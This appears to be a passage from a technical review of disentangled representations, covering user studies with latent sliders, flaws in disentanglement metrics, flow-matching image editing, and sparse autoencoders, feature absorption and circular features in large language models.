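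These results are stronger evidence for labelled training than for unlabelled disentanglement. Ross and colleagues required a p-value below 0.00011 to correct for 435 statistical tests. The published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.01 for the unlabelled β-TCVAE's advantage over the autoencoder, which misses that threshold. The β-TCVAE also reconstructs digits less accurately, which suggests that it can draw fewer kinds of digit, so random slider movements may reach the target more often. The labelled model's advantage over the autoencoder, by contrast, is probably larger than published in the ten-latent comparison, because the experiment excluded anyone who solved no questions. This kept 42% of the participants for the autoencoder and 88% for the labelled model.

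Ten students also thought aloud while using three of the MNIST models. All of them could name at least one latent of each β-TCVAE, one trained with labels and one without, but only 20% could name any latent of the autoencoder. Students agreed more often on names for the labelled model's latents, such as "rotation" and "thickness", than on names for the unlabelled model's, which included "add bottom left" and "3-5-6". When students could not work out what the sliders meant, they moved them one at a time and watched the agreement percentage, so solving a question does not prove that a student understood the model.

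### How many sliders can people use?

A code with one latent per factor may still have too many latents to control comfortably. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) gave 138 people a similar matching task with faces from StyleGAN2. The sliders controlled the directions in which the codes varied most, as found by principal component analysis. Each participant worked with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders.

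Each extra slider increased the number of actions by about 19%, which compounds to roughly five times as many actions with ten sliders as with one. It also added about 22 seconds to the task and made the result less accurate. Participants found individual sliders harder to interpret when there were more sliders. Small preview images along each slider reduced the number of actions, but there was no evidence that they made people faster or more accurate. When asked for improvements, 35% of those who answered wanted labels on the sliders.

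Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once. They expect people to be able to handle more latents when the latents are clearer, but they did not compare more and less disentangled models. The students in the MNIST study, however, reported understanding the labelled model less with ten latents (2.4 out of 5) than with five (3.6).

Later tools try to reduce this burden in other ways. *LatentGandr* (2026) divides the latent space into neighbourhoods and finds separate directions in each. On photographs of wild animals, six local directions described the codes more accurately than eight global ones. Users need fewer sliders at a time, but a slider may control a different property in each neighbourhood. *GANravel* (2023) lets users correct the directions themselves, so they specify the properties that an unsupervised method would have to discover. Its participants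 separated the properties they wanted in every task.

The tests of topological methods described earlier had no participants and relied on scores, plots and the researchers' own inspection, as with the StyleGAN directions found by TopDis. The matching task would suit TopDis because researchers could train the same base model with and without the topological loss and give both versions to users. The average gains in MIG from TopDis were below 0.1, so a test with only 15 people per model might not detect any benefit.

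### Separate factors without a name

A latent can follow exactly one factor and still be hard for a person to understand. Suppose a latent stores the six sprite sizes of dSprites in the order 3, 6, 1, 5, 2, 4. It determines the size completely, so MIG can be 1 and a random forest can predict the size from it. But as a user steadily increases the latent, the sprite alternately grows and shrinks.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, object that whether a representation is interpretable depends on who has to understand it. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, but the word means nothing to the patient. They propose a property called alignment, which compares the model's concepts with that person's own. Disentanglement is necessary for alignment but does not guarantee it.

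Labels do not fully solve the problem either, because a latent trained to represent one concept can also carry information about another, which Marconato and colleagues describe as concept leakage. A latent labelled "smile", for example, might also encode the angle of the head. They show that leakage is a failure of disentanglement, so users can misunderstand what a latent does even when it has a familiar name.

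Scores can miss such mixing. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) criticises existing scores for considering one latent at a time. Suppose half the faces in a dataset smile, half wear glasses, and the two properties are independent. One latent records the smile, another the glasses, and a third whether exactly one of the two is present. The third latent alone doesn't help predict either property, so MIG for the two properties is 1, even though this latent changes whenever just one of them changes.

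Dependence between factors causes a different error. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that when one factor is partly a function of another, scores mix how predictable a factor is with how well the code separates it. For instance, if the length of a shadow depends on the height of a lamp, a latent for the lamp's height will also predict the shadow's length.

A computed measure of interpretability has similar limits. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict each factor from a recommendation model's code for a user. They used LIME and SHAP, two methods for estimating how much each input contributes to a prediction, to measure how much the classifiers differed in which latents they relied on. This measure correlated strongly with DCI disentanglement (coefficients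 from 0.51 to 0.95). But both quantities come from the same classifiers and tend to be high when each latent matters for only one factor, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. It also does not show that anyone would understand the latents, because the study had no human participants.

### Do separate factors help with other tasks?

Researchers also expected disentangled codes to make other tasks easier. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste and others tested this with visual puzzles similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver must find the image that completes a pattern. They trained 3,600 puzzle-solving models on codes from 360 unsupervised models. Codes that were more disentangled led to better results, mainly by letting the solvers learn from fewer examples.

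Another 2019 study, *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* by Locatello and others, compared disentanglement with the fairness of predictions in more than 12,600 models. For example, a classifier may have to predict an object's shape and ignore its colour. If a latent mixes the two, changing only the colour may change the prediction. Several disentanglement scores correlated consistently with fairer predictions, though this does not prove that disentanglement caused the improvement.

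The results were more clearly disappointing for generalisation to new combinations of factors. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero and others left some combinations out of the training data and tested whether three kinds of VAE could reconstruct them. The models succeeded only in the easier cases, however disentangled they were. Giving the decoder perfectly separated factors did not help, so the learned codes were not the only problem. A decoder trained without images of hearts on the right side may fail to produce one even when its input specifies the shape and position correctly.

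*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi and others) tested disentangled representations on about a million simulated images and 1,800 labelled photographs of a robot. Disentanglement predicted how well performance on a task would carry over to new conditions if the encoder had trained on similar images. It predicted this much less well when the images were also new to the encoder, as the real photographs were.

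More recently, Dervishaj and colleagues compared five recommendation models on four datasets of films, music, businesses and children's books, and found no consistent relation between disentanglement and the quality of the recommendations. MacridVAE, a model designed to separate users' interests, gave the best recommendations overall but had the lowest disentanglement score on the film data. A simple matrix method with no disentanglement objective had the highest disentanglement score on two datasets. The factors were rough because the researchers had to construct them from item categories. They also could not reproduce earlier scores, obtaining 0.19 for a β-VAE on the film data, compared with a published value of 0.75.

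In 2026, Chi and colleagues tested how well classifiers work with few labels. On 3D Shapes, a classifier using codes from their flow-matching method was 89.0% as accurate when trained on 100 labelled images as when trained on 10,000. The figure for the best diffusion method was 86.3%. On MPI3D, the two figures were 75.9% and 75.7%. Across the five methods tested, those with higher DCI disentanglement tended to lose less accuracy with fewer labels. But all five aim to separate factors, so the comparison does not show how much they improve on codes from a method without that aim. The figures are also ratios, so they can be high even when the classifier is inaccurate with 10,000 labels.

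### Editing images with flow matching

Newer generators often represent factors as tokens, short vectors that guide a network as it draws an image. In the flow-matching method of Chi and colleagues, a fixed encoder first compresses the image into a small grid of numbers, $z_1$. A second encoder computes 20 numbers, and a separate small network turns each of them into a token. The generator starts from random noise $z_0$ and learns how to move it towards $z_1$ along a straight line:

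$$z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1.$$

The velocity along this line is always $z_1 - z_0$. If a number starts at −1 and should end at 3, for example, its velocity is 4 and it reaches 1 at the halfway point. During training, the network sees $z_t$, the time $t$ and the set of tokens $S$, and predicts the velocity. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(z_t,S,t)-(z_1-z_0)\big\|^2.$$

Paths through the same $z_t$ could end at many different images. The tokens reduce the uncertainty about which image is correct, so the token encoder learns during training to encode useful information about the image. To generate an image, the method starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities.

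This loss does not require different tokens to represent different factors. Chi and colleagues therefore divide the predicted velocity among the tokens. At each location $p$ in the grid, token $i$ receives a share $a_i(p)$, and the shares add up to 1. Its part of the velocity is $v_i(p)=a_i(p)\,v(p)$. A penalty then discourages overlap between the parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{\langle v_i,v_j\rangle}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}\right)^2.$$

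Suppose there are two tokens and two locations with equal velocity. If each token receives half of each location, the penalty is 1. If one token receives 0.9 of the first location and 0.1 of the second, and the other token receives the rest, the penalty is about 0.05. It reaches zero only if each location belongs entirely to one token. The penalty therefore suits factors that occupy different regions, such as the colours of the floor and the wall. Its value is less obvious for factors such as an object's shape and colour, which affect many of the same locations.

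EncDiff, a diffusion method from 2024, is a close comparison. It also guides its generator with factor tokens, but learns to remove noise from images instead of following a straight path. Chi and colleagues even reuse its token encoder. DyGA, a diffusion method from 2025, groups latent values around movable centres. Their DCI disentanglement scores were as follows:

| Method | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D, simple renderings |
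|---|---|---|---|
| EncDiff | 0.279 ± 0.022 | 0.969 ± 0.030 | 0.685 ± 0.044 |
| DyGA | 0.414 ± 0.013 | 0.938 ± 0.001 | 0.627 ± 0.002 |
| Flow matching without the penalty | 0.448 ± 0.046 | 0.946 ± 0.021 | 0.637 ± 0.041 |
| Flow matching with the penalty | 0.487 ± 0.034 | 0.977 ± 0.032 | 0.710 ± 0.022 |

The full method has the highest average on all three datasets, but its lead over EncDiff is within the spreads on 3D Shapes and MPI3D. Without the penalty, flow matching scores below EncDiff on those two datasets, so the straight paths alone do not explain the improvement. How the tokens enter the generator matters more. The MPI3D score fell to 0.440 when Chi and colleagues replaced cross-attention with simpler conditioning. Cross-attention lets each location draw on individual tokens.

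The method edits an image by replacing one of its tokens with the matching token from another image and generating the result. Selected pictures from 3D Shapes show separate swaps for all six factors, such as moving the wall colour of one scene into another while the rest stays the same, but there is no count of how often a swap changes other properties. On CelebA photographs, the method separated the labelled attributes about as well as DyGA (a score of 0.913 compared with 0.905) and produced more realistic images by the usual automatic measure. Neither result shows what happens to unlabelled properties during an edit.

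Using more tokens can improve the disentanglement score but make the model less convenient to control. On MPI3D, raising the number of tokens from 10 to 30 increased DCI disentanglement from 0.649 to 0.757, but completeness fell from 0.609 to 0.573, which means the information about each factor was spread over more tokens. A user would then have 30 controls for seven factors and might need several of them to change one property.

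Models can also be trained directly for selective edits. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) divides a person's skill into subskills, each with its own part of the code. It swaps one part and measures whether the changes in predicted movement are concentrated in that subskill's features. Leaving these swaps out of training substantially lowered all its interpretability measures. AE-LC, a comparison model with labels for the features, also did consistently worse than the full method. Training on the effects of changing a latent may therefore be more useful for control than labels for what it represents.

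### Removing what scientists already know

Scientists may want to find a property that nobody has named yet. *What We Don't C* (Rogers, Croft and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching to remove known features from an existing code, so that the remaining features are easier to see. The method leaves the original encoder unchanged and is not meant to give every factor its own latent.

The method trains a flow from a normal distribution to the codes, with the known features as an extra input. It then runs the flow backwards, from an image's code to a point in the normal distribution. The flow receives the known features separately, so this point does not need to contain them. If the flow is perfect, the points have the same distribution whatever the known features are, so nobody can recover those features from the points.

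Rogers and colleagues first tested this on points in four clusters. When the flow received each point's cluster as input, the final positions contained no information about the cluster. A linear formula could then recover how far each point had been from its cluster's centre along each axis. Without the cluster as input, the formula explained only about 30% of the variance in these distances.

They next coloured handwritten digits with random amounts of red, green and blue, and gave the flow the digit, the red value and the green value. In a two-dimensional plot of the original codes, the digits formed clear groups but the blue value had no obvious pattern. After the reverse flow, the groups almost disappeared and the blue value changed gradually across the plot. A researcher who didn't know about the blue value might have noticed it there. Rogers and colleagues suggest repeating the process,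 naming and removing each new feature. They also apply the method to images of galaxies.

Removing a known feature can change the meaning of what remains. In the earlier example of height and weight, a perfect flow that removes height would leave weight relative to height. A medical researcher may want that measure, but it is not the original factor, weight.

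## Does the idea carry over to large language models?

The methods described so far learn codes for small images that vary in a few known ways. A large language model already has codes. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama 2 7B, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Researchers who want to know what these numbers represent face the same problem of separating factors.

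The methods developed on small images do not transfer directly to language models. Nobody can list all the factors of text, which include spelling, grammar, tone and facts about every person and place it might mention, so no text dataset can include every combination of their values, as dSprites does for its images. The properties that a model represents, which researchers usually call features, also seem to far outnumber the coordinates of an activation, so they cannot each have their own coordinate.

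### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than its activations have coordinates by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

For example, two coordinates can hold three features whose directions are 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers the feature exactly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature looks half as strong as it is.

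A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover the features from the activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $h$ is the code, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. The penalty is the sum of the latents' values times a weight λ, and it pushes most latents to zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The columns have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

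The VAEs in earlier sections described every image with the same ten latents. The SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 active ones per token. So a disentangled code describes every input by the same few factors, while an SAE describes each token by the few features that apply to it, out of thousands.

The sparsity penalty can change when a code is rotated, unlike the losses that depend only on distances between codes. If a token activates one feature, its code might be (1, 0), and rotating this by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum from 1 to 1.41. But if two features are always active together, the same rotation turns (1, 1) into (0, 1.41) and lowers the sum from 2 to 1.41, so the penalty favours merging them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that no unsupervised reconstruction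 objective can reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions.

### Changing one fact about a city

Scores such as MIG and DCI need a full list of factors. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, avoid this by testing a few attributes of familiar things. Their dataset covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. To test whether a set of latents encodes only a city's continent, they proceed as follows:

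1. Give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", to which it should answer "Europe".
2. Run it on a sentence about Tokyo and record the values of the chosen latents.
3. Put these values into the code for Paris, decode the code into an activation, and let the model continue. It should now answer "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement with the prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

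The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B and reported the best layer for each. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | Labels used in learning the features | New entities | New prompts |
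|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | none | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE with 16,384 latents | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | correct answers after a replacement | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | the same, plus answers that should not change | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a small set of directions by training directly on such replacements. Even the PCA and SAE results rely on labels at one step, because Huang and colleagues used a classifier to choose the latents for each attribute.

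The SAE scored slightly worse than a replacement with no effect, which would get about 0 for Cause and 100 for Iso, an average of 50. Its reconstruction error may be part of the reason, because it disturbs the activation even before any latent changes. Huang and colleagues connect the weak results of unsupervised methods with the earlier findings of Locatello and colleagues. However, the comparison favours multi-task DAS, because that method's training loss closely matches the score.

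Some attributes stayed entangled under all five supervised methods, notably country with language and latitude with longitude. This may reflect the model rather than a fault in the methods. A model that has learned which languages go with which countries may not represent the two separately, and the test sometimes requires a contradiction, such as Paris being in Japan but still in Europe.

### Comparing many SAEs

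SAEBench is a set of eight tests that Karvonen and colleagues ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven types. One test is a version of RAVEL for cities and Nobel laureates, where the latents are chosen by training on both halves of the score. A supervised method scored 0.87 on this test, with Gemma 2 2B as the language model.

Two new tests set latents to zero instead of replacing them. In the first, a classifier trained on biased data predicts profession partly from gender. If a few latents contain all the information about gender and little else, zeroing them should make the classifier better at predicting profession. The second test trains a separate classifier for each of several classes, then zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. This should make only that class's classifier worse.

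The Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features together, did best on both new tests and on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity, although two other types of SAE reconstructed the activations better. Good reconstruction was therefore a poor guide to disentanglement, as it was for VAEs. Most types also got better at reconstruction but worse at isolating concepts as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000.

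More sparsity did not always help either. Scores on RAVEL and on the test with several classes were highest with more than 400 active latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse code has to combine several concepts in each active latent. They caution that their tests cover only the few concepts with reliable labels. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage on the test with gender and profession disappeared on a smaller language model.

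### Splitting and absorption

Wider SAEs often split a feature into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This kind of split is fairly harmless because a person can recognise both latents and combine them.

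Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it stayed at zero for the token "short". A second latent, which responded to variants of "short", supplied the missing information. When Chanin and colleagues set this second latent to zero, the model became much less able to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, so that direction was responsible.

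The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each must activate both on the token "short", for a total penalty of 2. If the "short" latent instead points in the combined direction, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a penalty of 1.41. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but when one could occur only together with another, it absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

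Absorption breaks two of the properties that Eastwood and Williams defined. The "short" latent encodes two features, so it is not disentangled in their narrow sense, and information about the first letter is spread over many latents, so the code is not complete. The cause is similar to the problem with total correlation in the height and weight example. The sparsity penalty, like the total correlation penalty, can favour the wrong code when the true factors depend on each other. Such dependence is normal in language, where, for example, every pig is a mammal.

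Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Absorption matters most when someone wants to use a latent to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour, because the examples usually shown for a latent are the ones that activate it most strongly, and these do not include the cases it misses.

### Is there one correct set of features?

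Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with the penalty described above were more stable than those that keep only the largest latents. Paulo and Belrose still advise treating the result as a useful way to divide the activations, rather than a full list of the features a model really uses.

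The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Latents from a large SAE often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one, so they were not basic units. In an example from earlier work that Chanin and colleagues cite, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size to suit the task. The user then has to decide how finely to divide the features, much as someone applying the symmetry definition had to decide whether position was one factor or two.

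Two theoretical results give some reason for optimism, under strong conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise the SAE loss if the code is wide enough, the features' directions do not overlap positively, and the features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a training algorithm that provably recovers the features under a particular statistical model, even when they outnumber the coordinates. Both results rely on assumptions that the impossibility theorem does not make. The first result's rarity condition fails whenever one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

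### Days of the week on a circle

All of this assumes that each feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that need several directions. A feature is reducible in their sense if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds might never be active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate always limits the other.

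An SAE is likely to represent such a feature with many latents that have similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents by direction, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the right order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

To test whether models use the circles that represent days of the week, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so having them does not guarantee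 that a model can do the arithmetic.

The shape of a representation does not show how a model calculates with it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle but does not add them by moving around it. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for other sums, then converts 14 to February. The circle may therefore supply the starting month while the addition happens elsewhere.

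An SAE needs multiple latents to represent a circle, and it can use them in different ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish a global solution, in which a small group of latents spans the whole curve, from a local one, in which each latent covers a short stretch. With the local solution, someone who reads latents one at a time might find those for "Monday" and "Tuesday" but miss the circle that connects them.

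### A ring or seven points?

If the circle of weekdays is continuous, the points between two days should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day moved the activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such curves match distances between the model's outputs.

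Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more closely. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved activations along it in equal steps. In an early layer, these steps barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. The output changed smoothly only when they intervened close to the output, where the model has little computation left.

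The time of day shifted activations around the circle by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted activations about as much as the time of day did. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the effect of the preceding words.

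The evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, at least for weekdays. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim note that a substantial part of the step-like pattern, but not all of it, arises because the possible outputs include the names of the days. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

Finding a loop with persistent homology would not settle the matter. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 produce a loop that lasts from a distance of 0.87 to 1.95, which is a long bar, even though there is nothing between the points. The bars for connected pieces are more informative here, because the seven points stay separate until 0.87, while the pieces of a densely sampled ring join at distances near zero.

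### Topological methods for language models

Researchers have begun to apply persistent homology to language models, mainly for analysis. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) computes barcodes for connected components and loops in clouds of activations. *TIPS* (2026) does the same for the tokens of a single prompt, layer by layer. Both describe the shape of the activations but do not test whether individual SAE latents stand for separate features. No known topological loss trains an SAE to separate features, though little work has been done in this area.

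TopDis could not fill this role without changes. An SAE's decoder is linear, so raising one latent by the same amount for every token adds the same vector to every reconstructed activation. The distances between activations stay the same, so RTD is zero whether the latent represents one feature or mixes several. TopDis's percentile shift would change the distances, but it assumes that latents are roughly normally distributed, and an SAE latent is zero for most tokens. A topological loss would probably have to compare activations in the model's later layers, or its outputs, where the effect of a shift depends on the rest of the text.
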